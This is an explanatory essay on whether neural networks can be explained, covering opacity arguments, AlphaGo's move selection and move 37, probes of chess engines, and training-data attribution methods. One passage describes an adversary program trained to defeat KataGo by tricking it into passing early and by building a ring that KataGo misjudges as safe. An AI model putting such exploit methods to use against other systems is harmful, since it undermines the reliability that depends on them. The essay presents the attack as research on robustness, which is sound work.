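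In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, Erik Hoel objects that a workspace theory reduced to reportability is scientifically trivial, and that the whole analysis derives from the lens. He is criticising the work's implications for consciousness, but his objection also raises the suspicion that the method guarantees its results, because a lens built to find patterns that make the model say words will find patterns that affect what it says. Gurnee and colleagues accept this for the model's reports. The method less obviously guarantees that the same patterns will carry unspoken steps such as "spider". Swapping the unspoken step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of its depth, which suggests that the model uses the step before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that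 the pattern for "spider" changed the answer only because it already contained some of the pattern for "8".

The J-space as a whole is not a decision point. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that it consists of patterns over the same units that carry the automatic processing, not a dedicated group of units. It extends over more than half of the model's layers, from a little over a third of the way through to just before the output. Many outputs, such as the choice to continue in Spanish, do not depend on it at all. The lens provides a list of concepts, but Gurnee and colleagues do not yet know what brings a concept into the J-space, or how the model combines "spider" and "legs" into a question about the legs of a spider.

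Some individual outputs, however, come closer to being decided in one place. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the "spider" step works much like the shape test in the tree: it stands for something people can name, and changing it alone changes the answer as they would expect. The premise that no single step makes the decision is therefore too broad, though it still holds for outputs that come from automatic processing and for the three in ten prompts in which the swap failed. A bank could not assume that its own network would decide a loan application through one nameable step.

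### Whether decision points would make a network clear

Even where the premise is true, it may not be why networks are hard to explain. Søgaard's test for sources of opacity helps to check this. The researcher starts with a model that everyone agrees is transparent, such as a small decision tree, adds one property that deep networks have, and checks whether the model has become opaque. If it has, that property is enough to cause opacity. Søgaard explains why taking properties away from a network would not work. If a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences won't make it easy, but that doesn't show that long sentences are harmless.

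Søgaard applies the test to five properties that various writers have blamed, and to both inference-opacity (not knowing why the model gives its outputs) and training-opacity (not knowing how the data produced the parameters). Besides small decision trees, Søgaard starts from naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate from simple counts how strongly each word (for example) points to each category, and then combine these estimates. The verdicts are:

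| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Parameters without a defined meaning | No | No |
| Incremental training | No | Yes, unless the order of the data makes no difference |

Size is the only property that causes inference-opacity on its own. A person can understand that a naive Bayes classifier labelled a film review positive because eight good words outweighed four bad ones. As the review gets longer, there are soon more words that matter than anyone can keep in mind. But each parameter still comes from a simple count, so even a huge classifier of this kind is not training-opaque.

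Continuous values and nonlinearity do not by themselves make a network hard to explain, because people cope with both all the time. The small naive Bayes model uses continuous probabilities. A ReLU is a rule with a threshold, like a tax that applies only above a certain income, and decision trees are also nonlinear.

Parameters without a defined meaning come closest to the complaint that there is "no inherent meaning to the hidden nodes". Søgaard replies that hidden units are like the intermediate quantities that scientists use. Someone who calculates momentum multiplies mass by velocity, and mass is the product of volume and density. A small decision tree with a test on mass would be clear. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty with networks, since physicists already have the concept of mass, whereas a hidden unit may combine its inputs in a way nobody has a word for. But when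 the inputs are few, people can describe the combination without naming it, as with h1 and h2 in the small network.

Incremental training adjusts the parameters batch by batch, so the result may depend on the order of the data. Even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if thousands of examples have adjusted each of them and nobody recorded the order. Inference-opacity does not depend on this history. If, by an extraordinary coincidence, a network's random starting weights were identical to those of a trained network, the two networks would be equally hard to understand.

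The philosopher Florian Boge makes a related distinction between two dimensions of opacity. In Søgaard's summary, how-opacity concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, and what-opacity concerns what it has learned. Boge holds that what-opacity does not reduce to how-opacity and is unique to deep networks. Søgaard doubts that it is unique to them, at least if it is close to inference-opacity, because people describe other learning methods as opaque in the same way.

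Someone might object that the properties cause opacity in combination. Søgaard answers that some methods, such as online random forests, are usually considered transparent even though they produce large models with undefined parameters through incremental training, and that the literature contains no example of a small model that is inference-opaque. Søgaard admits that neither point proves that size is the only cause. The lack of small opaque models is better evidence than the random forests, because if size alone is enough, a large random forest should be opaque too, whatever people usually call it.

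Søgaard's five properties do not include the lack of a decision point, but two of the models discussed so far show that decision points are neither necessary nor sufficient for transparency. The small network for sorting objects is transparent even though it has no useful decision point. A decision tree with a million tests consists entirely of decision points, yet it is opaque by Søgaard's standard.

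A network can also be rewritten to have decision points without becoming any clearer. Søgaard cites a result that networks can generally be translated into decision trees. For the small network, the tree needs only one test, whether x1 + x2 is greater than 1. If it is, the output is 2 − x1 − x2, and otherwise it is x1 + x2. In a larger network, each ReLU unit can be on or off, so 300 units could in principle produce 2^300 combinations, a 91-digit number. The tree might need a separate branch for each combination, and every test would involve a weighted sum of many inputs.

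Søgaard's definition of inference-opacity covers only global explanations, which are about why a model gives its outputs in general, so it leaves out an advantage that trees have in explaining single outputs. A perfectly balanced tree with 20 levels has 1,048,575 tests, but any one input passes through only 20 of them. Nobody can take in the whole tree, but a refused customer could read the 20 tests that led to the refusal, provided that each is about something the customer recognises. (In a lopsided tree, the path could be far longer.) A network has no such short path, because nearly every unit may contribute something to every output. The premise therefore does point to a difficulty for local explanations. They are harder to find in a network because researchers have to work out which contributions matter, but the case of 36 + 59 shows that they are not impossible.

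### Whether the internal values mean anything

Walid Saba, in *Communications of the ACM*, makes a much stronger claim: no explanation can ever come out of a neural network, because the values inside it do not mean anything that could be explained. Saba bases this on a critique of neural networks that the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published in 1988. The argument has three premises:

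1. There can be no explanation without semantics, that is, unless the parts of the system mean something.
2. There can be no semantics without invertible compositionality. When a system combines parts into a whole, it must be possible to get back from the whole to the parts.
3. Composition in deep networks is irreversible.

Therefore, deep networks cannot be explained.

Saba argues that a neuron's activation does not explain why a network labelled an image "building". Such an explanation might say that neuron 41435, which usually responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32, and that with an activation of 0.87 the label would have been "car". Saba objects that even if the neuron has only two inputs, infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights produce 0.87, so the original combination cannot be recovered from that number.

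The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The unit from *Speech and Language Processing* also has a total of 0.87, and nobody could recover the amounts behind it from the total alone. But anyone with a trace can calculate them, because the trace records the inputs and the weights are fixed after training. In Saba's view, a symbolic system is explainable because it keeps a record of how it put the parts together, and a trace is such a record. Losing information also doesn't make a step meaningless. The number 95 is the sum of 36 and 59, and also of 40 and 55, but people can still explain how they arrived at it.

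A trace shows where a value came from but not what it stands for, so Saba's point about meaning needs a separate answer. Saba concedes that a group of hidden units together usually represents something recognisable, such as a cat's whiskers. Researchers have since found many such patterns, and Anthropic reported extracting millions of features from the middle layer of an earlier model, Claude 3.0 Sonnet. Causal tests provide evidence that people are not simply reading meanings into these patterns. When researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. If the original feature were meaningless, there would be no reason for that change.

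Another of these tests bears directly on composition. Gurnee and colleagues took several prompts asking for France's capital, language and continent, and made the same swap in each, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China". The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. The pattern kept its identity in different combinations, which is close to what Saba says networks cannot do. Across countries, months, animals and number words, however, the swap put the right answer first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words, possibly because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because its patterns for them do not match the ones the lens finds.

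Saba's conclusion that no explanation is possible is therefore too strong, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about structure remains partly open. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same concepts. A list of active features would look much the same for both, so an explanation of how a model responds to either sentence would also have to show how the model represents who bit whom.

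## What can and cannot be explained about AlphaGo's moves

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one in March 2016. People often cite one of its moves as proof that nobody can explain what a neural network does. The program is a good test of that claim because it chose each move at an identifiable step. Its developers at Google DeepMind combined neural networks with ordinary code, and the ordinary code picked each move using a one-line rule.

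### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. Silver, Huang and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* how AlphaGo chose its moves by checking very few of them.

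A policy network takes in the board and gives every legal move a probability, which the program uses to choose which moves to examine first. A value network takes in the board and outputs one number, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. AlphaGo also used playouts, in which a much simpler program plays the game out to the end from a given position, taking about two microseconds to pick each move, compared with three milliseconds for the policy network.

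A procedure called tree search combines these parts by running a large number of simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a sequence of moves until it reaches a position at the edge of what the search has explored. At every step along the way, it takes the move with the highest total of

Q + u, where u = k × P × √(N_all) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. The bonus u grows with P, the policy network's probability for the move (the prior), and shrinks with N, the number of times the search has already tried it. N_all is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and k is a constant that sets how widely the search explores.

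At the end of the sequence, AlphaGo evaluates the new position by averaging the value network's number and the result of one playout (1 for a win, −1 for a loss). If the network gives 0.3 and the playout ends in a win, the position's value is 0.65. The search then updates Q and N for every move on the path and starts again. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

Suppose the search has made 100 visits to three candidate moves, and k is 1:

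| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 89 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.30 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

The next simulation tries B, which has a decent prior and few visits. If B's average stays at 0.05, seven more visits reduce its bonus enough for C to overtake it. If C's average then holds at 0.20 and the others don't improve, C will eventually receive most of the visits. AlphaGo will then play C, although the policy network gave it a prior of only 1 per cent, because the prior matters a great deal early in the search but very little by the end.

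### Why the final rule does not satisfy a Go player

Playing the most visited move is a decision point by any standard, because if another move had been visited most, AlphaGo would have played that one. Silver and colleagues used visit counts instead of the highest average value because a few outliers affect the count less.

But a Go player who asks why AlphaGo played C will not be content to hear that C had the most visits. C had so many because the positions after it had a higher average value. Half of the reason for that is that Black tended to win the playouts. The other half is that the value network gave those positions high numbers, and the explanation goes no further than those numbers. The small decision tree tested the shape of the object, but AlphaGo's final test only compares how often the search visited each move, so it identifies the chosen move without referring to anything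 on the board.

The playouts are easier to understand than the value network. The simple program behind them weights small local patterns of stones, much as a linear regression weights named inputs. AlphaGo could run on playouts alone, but it was weaker without the value network, the part that people find hardest to explain. The version that mixed both evaluations won at least 95 per cent of its games against the other variants. With the value network alone, AlphaGo was still stronger than every other Go program that the team tested.

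The search statistics are still useful. For one move in an informal game against the European champion Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues published all of them: the value network's estimates, the averages from playouts, the prior for each move, the share of simulations that went to each, and the sequence of play that the search expected. Fan Hui did not play the reply that AlphaGo had predicted, but in his commentary after the game he preferred it to his own. A strong player could therefore learn from these statistics, for example by seeing which alternatives the program had considered and what it expected the opponent to do. The statistics did not give the reason for each evaluation. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, were better able to give such reasons because its evaluation function was written by hand.

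### From human games to self-play

AlphaGo's evaluations come without stated reasons, but the games it learned from might provide some. Human players often defend a move by saying that a champion played it in a similar position. Whether AlphaGo could do something similar depends on the version, and accounts of the program often confuse the versions.

The version of AlphaGo that played Lee learned first from games by human experts and then by playing against itself, as *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) confirms. Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, describes its decisions at the time of that match as "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play", which is true of a later program but not of this one.

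The version in the 2016 paper began with 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an online server. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the human player's next move, and it was right 57 per cent of the time on positions it had not trained on. A copy of this network then improved through self-play, generating its own training data by playing against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games, but the original worked better for proposing moves in the search. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans choose a varied range of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on the single best one.

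The value network learned from self-play. The team had first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results of those games instead of learning to judge new positions. They replaced the data with 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself. So even in 2016, someone looking for human precedents could find them for AlphaGo's proposals but not for its evaluations. (The humans still had an indirect influence, since the network that played those games had started out by imitating them.)

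AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program with a single network that outputs both the move probabilities, p, and the value, v. It starts with random weights, so its first games are random too. Training then repeats a loop:

1. The program plays games against itself. For each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the current network but without playouts, and records π, the share of visits that each move received. It picks its move at random according to these shares.
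2. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program labels each position in the game with z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
4. The improved network guides the next round of games.

The loss for one position is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the legal moves a. The last term adds up the squares of all the weights θ and multiplies them by a small constant c, which discourages large weights. Suppose a position has three legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the search spends 20, 70 and 10 per cent of its visits on them. The network's value is 0.2, and the player to move wins. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the second is 1.43. If training brought the probabilities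 into line with the search, the second term would fall to 0.80, its lowest possible value for these shares.

The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose on its own. The network learns to propose immediately the moves that the search needed 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from those better proposals. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games this way in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

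This training loop contains no human examples, and its only outside information is the rules of Go, including the rule that decides who won. The training positions most like the one on the board would each come with the share of search visits each move received and the result of the game. The visit shares came from a search guided by an earlier version of the same network, so citing them would only show that the program favors this move because it used to favor similar ones. The result is better evidence because it does not depend on the network's evaluations, but it covers a whole game and does not show which move won it. The games also have no annotations, and the players had no stated intentions.

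Although AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, some of what it learned fits human concepts. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and its games came to show familiar ideas such as influence, territory and keeping the initiative. It sometimes learned things in a strange order. Beginners learn early about ladders, long chases that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them late in its training. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often began with a "three-three invasion", a well-known way of taking the corner from an opponent, but it later preferred a variation that was new to professionals.

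DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within 24 hours. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a qualitatively different way of playing. By then, professionals were copying some of AlphaGo's openings in tournaments. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reports that no one fully understood why some of these openings worked, and that professionals who copied them did not have clearly consistent success.

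### Move 37

AlphaGo's most famous move was move 37 of the second game against Lee. It was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Shoulder hits are common, but this one was on the fifth line from the edge, further out than players expected. One match commentator checked the screen to see whether there had been a mistake.

After the match, DeepMind announced on Google's blog that the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". Fan Hui attributes the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations. The policy network trained on human games produces estimates of this kind, so the figure is most likely its prior probability for that point on the board. In that case, it measured how rarely a human expert would choose the move, not how good the move was, how hard it is to understand, or how likely AlphaGo was to play it. The exact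 number may also be unreliable, because a network can predict common moves well but very rare ones poorly.

The same blog post gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won, yet nobody concludes that this move has no explanation.

In 2017 the robot ethicist Alan Winfield said of AlphaGo's surprising move, "We still can't explain it" (*Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, Scientific American). Whether he was right depends on what we want explained.

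The search provides one explanation of move 37. AlphaGo played it because the simulations visited that point most often, which can happen despite a tiny prior if the average value is high enough, as with move C in the example. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post from the days of the match, reports that a member of the AlphaGo team explained during the broadcast of the third game how the move had come about. The public got more of the statistics that September. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, describes analyses of all five games by Fan Hui and two other professionals, which included AlphaGo's real-time assessments.

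Another explanation would identify what made the value network rate the positions after move 37 highly. It might have been the black stones' reach into the centre, the weakness of a white group, or some combination that players have no word for. Winfield was right about this kind of explanation, because nobody had worked out what the value network responded to. DeepMind had not released the weights, so people outside the company couldn't try.

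Go players, however, wanted explanations in terms of Go, and began to produce them within hours. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, connected the move, a shoulder hit, with two of AlphaGo's earlier ones. Move 15 had looked premature, and AlphaGo had added to it with move 29. In Kierulf's reading, the shoulder hit made "the whole thing work" and left AlphaGo with 10 points of territory there. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* emphasises the stone's influence on the centre and the upper part of the board.

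These are real explanations of why the move was good, and later analysis supports that judgment. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. But experts who agree that a move is good can still disagree about what it achieved. Hassabis calls move 37 decisive because the stone turned out to be in the right place about a hundred moves later, while the *Stonefight* post denies that the move won the game analytically. Both accounts, like Kierulf's, were plausible explanations of AlphaGo, but no one knew whether they were faithful because nobody had compared them with what happened inside the value network.

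### Human concepts inside chess networks

Researchers have since looked inside networks of this type, mostly in chess. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from self-play alone. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) summarises two studies of AlphaZero's internal activations.

In the earlier one, from 2022, Thomas McGrath and others began with concepts that chess players already use, such as having more material or having both bishops. For each concept, they trained a simple linear model, called a probe, to detect it from the network's activations. AlphaZero was trained without human games or chess books, but its activations contained information about many of these concepts. The researchers also searched for patterns without deciding in advance what to look for. Some matched recognisable facts, such as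 which squares the opponent's pieces can reach, but most of the patterns in the later layers had no interpretation.

A probe can detect a concept that the network does not use, just as transistors in the 6502 microprocessor tracked the brightness of the screen but had nothing to do with it. So the study shows that probes can detect human concepts inside AlphaZero, but not that these concepts determine its moves.

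Lisa Schut and others (2025) looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people did not already have. They compared its activations along strong and weak lines of play from the same position to find what separated them. They kept a concept only if another program could learn it and if it appeared more clearly in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. They then taught the concepts to four grandmasters by showing them example positions and testing whether they could work out the idea. No one had to put the concept into words, which suits a game like Go, where Hassabis says top players often report that a move simply felt right. But an explanation that only a grandmaster can absorb, and only from examples, would not help a customer who was refused a loan.

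### A solution that the network finds and then discards

A study of another chess program suggests that even if a network carries out a recognisable procedure, that procedure may not be the reason for its outputs. Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source engine, learns by self-play like AlphaZero and normally combines its network with tree search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the network without the search.

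They built on work by Erik Jenner and others (2024), who had found that the network looks ahead. When it solves a puzzle, its activations represent both the move it is about to play and later moves in the winning line. When Jenner's team replaced the activations for a single square with those from a slightly altered position, the effect on the output was unusually large if that square was the target of a future move. Cutting a single connection that carries information from a later move's square to the first move's square also had a large effect. And a probe could read the later move from the activations.

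Sandmann and colleagues then tested what move the network would play if it stopped early. They switched off everything the later layers contribute and passed the result through the network's normal final step. In many puzzles, stopping at a middle layer produced the winning move, but the complete network played a different one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", about 46 per cent of which end in checkmate.

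The researchers repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead had not failed. The late layers shifted the network towards safe play. In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. To test whether this preference for safety caused the wrong moves, the researchers altered the activations to counteract it, and the network then found the right move in 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

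Pointing to a procedure inside a network may therefore not be enough to explain its output. "The network looks a few moves ahead" accurately describes part of the computation, but in these puzzles it predicts the wrong move. A better explanation would also mention the preference for safety and identify the positions where it prevails. This explanation would still be short, and it would cover mistakes as well as successes. In most of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move survived until the last block of ordinary units, so these outputs come fairly close to having a decision point inside the network.

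The network also estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. The tree search would normally resolve this conflict by giving almost all its visits to the solution, and the visit counts serve as the network's training target. So an explanation of the network's move may not explain the engine's move, even though the engine relies on the network throughout.

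### Explaining the move instead of the engine

In October 2026, Press and Golubev published a different approach that requires no access to the network. It explains why one move is better than another in terms a player can use. Many people expected language models to give such explanations when asked, and the study tests how good those explanations are.

The engine first plays on from both moves, which gives two sets of positions. A language model then proposes a motif, a yes-or-no property such as "the opponent's king has few safe squares", written as a short program so a computer can check it. A good motif should be true after the better move and false after the worse one. It should also be false in "nearby negatives", positions in which the player made the better move but lost the advantage a few moves later. These positions help rule out motifs that fit the examples by accident. In one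 case, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the two moves perfectly, but it was also true after the advantage was lost.

The researchers test each motif on eight new good positions, eight new bad ones and eight new nearby negatives, and its score is the lowest of the three success rates. A motif that is correct for all the good and bad positions but only two of the nearby negatives scores 25 per cent.

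Language models did poorly when simply asked for motifs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1 per cent on average in chess, mostly because its motifs described superficial details such as the squares on which the queens stood. The new method, BinProp, first has the model build a collection of general motifs and keeps only those that are more common in winning than in losing positions across 200,000 examples. It then picks the ones that best fit the move in question. This raised Fable 5's chess score to 29.6 per cent, the highest of the eight models. In Go, its score rose from 15.9 to 31.4 per cent. One of the Go motifs compares how many stones each side has in groups that are close to capture.

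These scores are a large improvement but still low. Tossing a coin for each of the 24 positions would score about 35 per cent on average. This comparison makes the motifs look slightly worse than they are, because the positions in each set resemble one another, and a motif that is wrong about one is often wrong about most of the others. Still, the typical motif fails on at least one of the three sets.

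Fifteen titled chess players also compared explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 60 per cent of their 232 choices, and in 75 per cent of the choices on questions where they all agreed. Given the uncertainty, neither result rules out an even split.

Press and Golubev say that their score measures how well motifs separate good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". A motif can therefore score 100 per cent and still have nothing to do with how the engine chose the move. This hardly matters to players who want to improve, because they want to know why the move is good, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know when the engine will go wrong.

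### A flaw that winning had hidden

One could argue that AlphaGo's moves don't need explaining because the program plays so well. An essay published by the Future of Life Institute after the match describes how this attitude developed in chess. People could explain the moves of early programs by their quirks, such as a tendency to move the queen. As the programs improved, these explanations stopped working, and people could explain moves only by their purpose, which was to win the game. The essay compares someone who thinks they have spotted a mistake by AlphaGo to someone who thinks they can see an exploitable pattern in stock prices with the naked eye.

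Attacks on KataGo, which by then was stronger than any human, showed the limits of this view. In 2022 researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Its first successful strategy was to secure a small corner and scatter a few hopeless stones through the area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, as players do when they see nothing left to gain, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules used, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stones, so the adversary won. Human amateurs could beat the adversary fairly easily.

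Many Go players dismissed this as a technicality, because in a game between people, the players would remove the hopeless stones. The researchers' next attack was harder to dismiss. The adversary got KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring, then slowly surrounded the group and captured it. KataGo kept treating the group as safe until it was too late. A strong amateur learned the method and used it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help during the games.

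No one had noticed this weakness in millions of games of self-play, or in KataGo's games against people, because ordinary players almost never build such rings. The search statistics would not have revealed it either, since the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Someone who had studied KataGo's normal games might reasonably have said that it judges a group's safety by the room the group has left, as people do. That explanation would have predicted the program's moves well until the first ring appeared. The plausible explanation of the small network failed in the same way on the purple cylinder.

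The essay was right that people are unlikely to spot such a mistake by eye. It took a program trained against KataGo to find the flaw, though people could understand and copy the attack once they had seen it. The weakness could also affect explanations judged against a strong engine. Press and Golubev used KataGo to decide which positions in their Go study were winning, so if KataGo misjudged a ring, a motif that repeated the error would count as correct.

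## Whether training data can explain an output

The premise about training data is that the data are too large and unstructured to provide reasons for an output the way a doctor's earlier patients can. AlphaGo Zero's training games provided few such reasons, but most networks learn from material that people wrote or recorded, which seems more likely to provide them.

For a few models, anyone can check how much of this material there is. The Allen Institute for AI has published all the data behind its language model OLMo 2 32B, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, list how much the model received at each stage of training:

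| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (general text, mostly web pages) | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training (a smaller additional set) | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training (model answers, comparisons of answers, tasks with checkable results) | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

A person who spent one second on each document would need a century. The documents range from fan fiction about hobbits to worked mathematics problems. Outsiders usually can't read any of them, because most developers don't release their data. The blogger Willison notes that the institute's Olmo models (most recently Olmo 3) are unusual because they come with their full training data.

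### Leaving one example out

Nobody needs to read all the training data if there is a way to find the examples that affected an output. A precise test is to ask how the output would have differed if the developers had left a particular example out of training. If a bank's network refuses an applicant but would have approved them without one old, unpaid loan in its training data, then that loan made the difference.

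The direct way to measure this leave-one-out effect is to retrain the network once for every example. For a bank's network that learns from 20,000 past loans in one minute, this takes two weeks. For OLMo 2, it would take 3.2 billion training runs, each of them very expensive. Even one run per example is not enough, because chance events in training also change the output. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of 50 examples on GPT2-small, a language model from 2019. To average out chance, it repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

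### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect from the finished model. They come from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. They calculate what would happen if a training example counted slightly less, then extrapolate to removing it.

Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all n examples as low as possible. At that lowest point, the slopes of the individual losses cancel out. If one example counts a little less, its slope no longer cancels the others, and the parameters have to move until the slopes balance again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the average loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the parameters change. In a steep, narrow valley a small move is enough, while in a wide one it takes a larger move. For a network with many parameters,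 the curvature is a table called the Hessian, H, and dividing by it means multiplying by its inverse. The last step is to ask how much this move changes the loss on the output in question, the test loss. Together this gives

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × (gradient of test loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of training loss)

The last gradient is for the example to be removed. The factor 1/n is each example's weight in the average.

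Consider a model whose only parameter is the number it outputs, whatever the input. Its training examples are 1, 2 and 9, and the loss is the squared error. The average loss is lowest when the parameter is 4, the mean of the three numbers. If we remove the 9, the best value falls to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

- The slope of the loss for the 9 is 2 × (4 − 9) = −10.
- The curvature of the average loss is 2.
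- The estimated change in the parameter is 1/3 × 1/2 × (−10) = −1.67.

The estimate is therefore that the parameter will fall from 4 to 2.33, whereas the true mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The estimated change is in the right direction but only two-thirds as large as the true change, because the method treats removing a third of the data as a small adjustment. For a mean, the estimated change is always (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with a million examples the error would be negligible.

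Suppose the test example is 0. Its loss is 4² = 16, with a slope of 8, so the predicted change in loss is 8 × (−1.67) = −13.3. The loss actually falls to 1.5² = 2.25, a change of −13.75. The prediction is close only by luck. It uses too small a change in the parameter, which understates the drop in loss, but it also treats the slope as constant, which overstates the drop.

### What goes wrong in deep networks

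The loss for a mean has a single minimum and curves upwards on both sides of it. The formula needs the loss to behave similarly for every parameter of a network, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why this doesn't hold for deep networks.

Because many different sets of weights compute the same function, the parameters can change in some directions without affecting the loss. The curvature in those directions is 0, so the formula would have to divide by 0. Researchers can avoid this, but their methods shift the estimate away from the effect of leaving an example out. The formula also assumes that the slopes cancel out at the end of training, which they don't, because developers rarely train a network until its loss stops falling.

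Chance is another obstacle, because two networks trained on the same data can end up with different weights, depending on their random starting weights and on the order of the examples (the source of Søgaard's training-opacity). In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out that the data cannot explain this difference. Older methods could therefore only estimate how a new network would turn out on average if trained without a given example, whereas a refused customer wants to know about the particular network used in their case.

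Even a perfect leave-one-out measurement can be misleading. If a thousand web pages name the capital of France, deleting any one of them will change almost nothing, so each page's measured influence is close to zero even though the model learned the fact from them collectively. Examples can also affect what a model learns from other examples. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding one person's private details to the training data made a model about 7.5 times more likely to memorise those of other people.

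### How well newer methods predict retraining

*Concept Influence* describes datamodelling, a method that deals with groups of examples directly. Researchers train many models on different subsets of the data, then fit a simpler model that predicts an output from the list of examples included. Because the simpler model is fitted to the results of actual retraining, the method doesn't depend on curvature, but the training runs are expensive.

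Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, instead works backwards through every training step, much as backpropagation works backwards through a network's layers, and adds up how much each example contributed to the output. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the data beforehand, so that the same examples always produce the same network. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such calculation is enough to predict how removing any subset of the training data would change the output.

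To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 per cent of the training data, retrained the network, and repeated this with other random subsets. For a small image classifier, the losses MAGIC predicted had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Google's language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

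So the effect of training data on a deep network is predictable, at least on this scale. However, the Gemma experiment covered only fine-tuning, a short additional round of training on example instructions and answers, and not the far larger body of text the model had learned from earlier. The predictions also became less accurate when the researchers removed 20 per cent of the data, for much the same reason that the estimate for 1, 2 and 9 was off. And the calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, for each output to be explained. This is practical for a small image classifier, which took 15 minutes on one chip, but not for a chatbot's answers.

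For large language models, researchers mostly still use approximate influence functions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several recent studies found only a weak match between these estimates and the actual effects of changing the training data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two common tests of such methods, which are whether they can predict the results of retraining and whether they can find examples known to support the output.

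Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia, then trained another without the sentences that supported certain facts. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they removed sentences that mention both places. For rarer names, they removed sentences that mention either one. They then looked at 261 facts that only the first model had learned. They knew which sentences had made the difference for these facts, so they could check whether influence scores pointed to those sentences.

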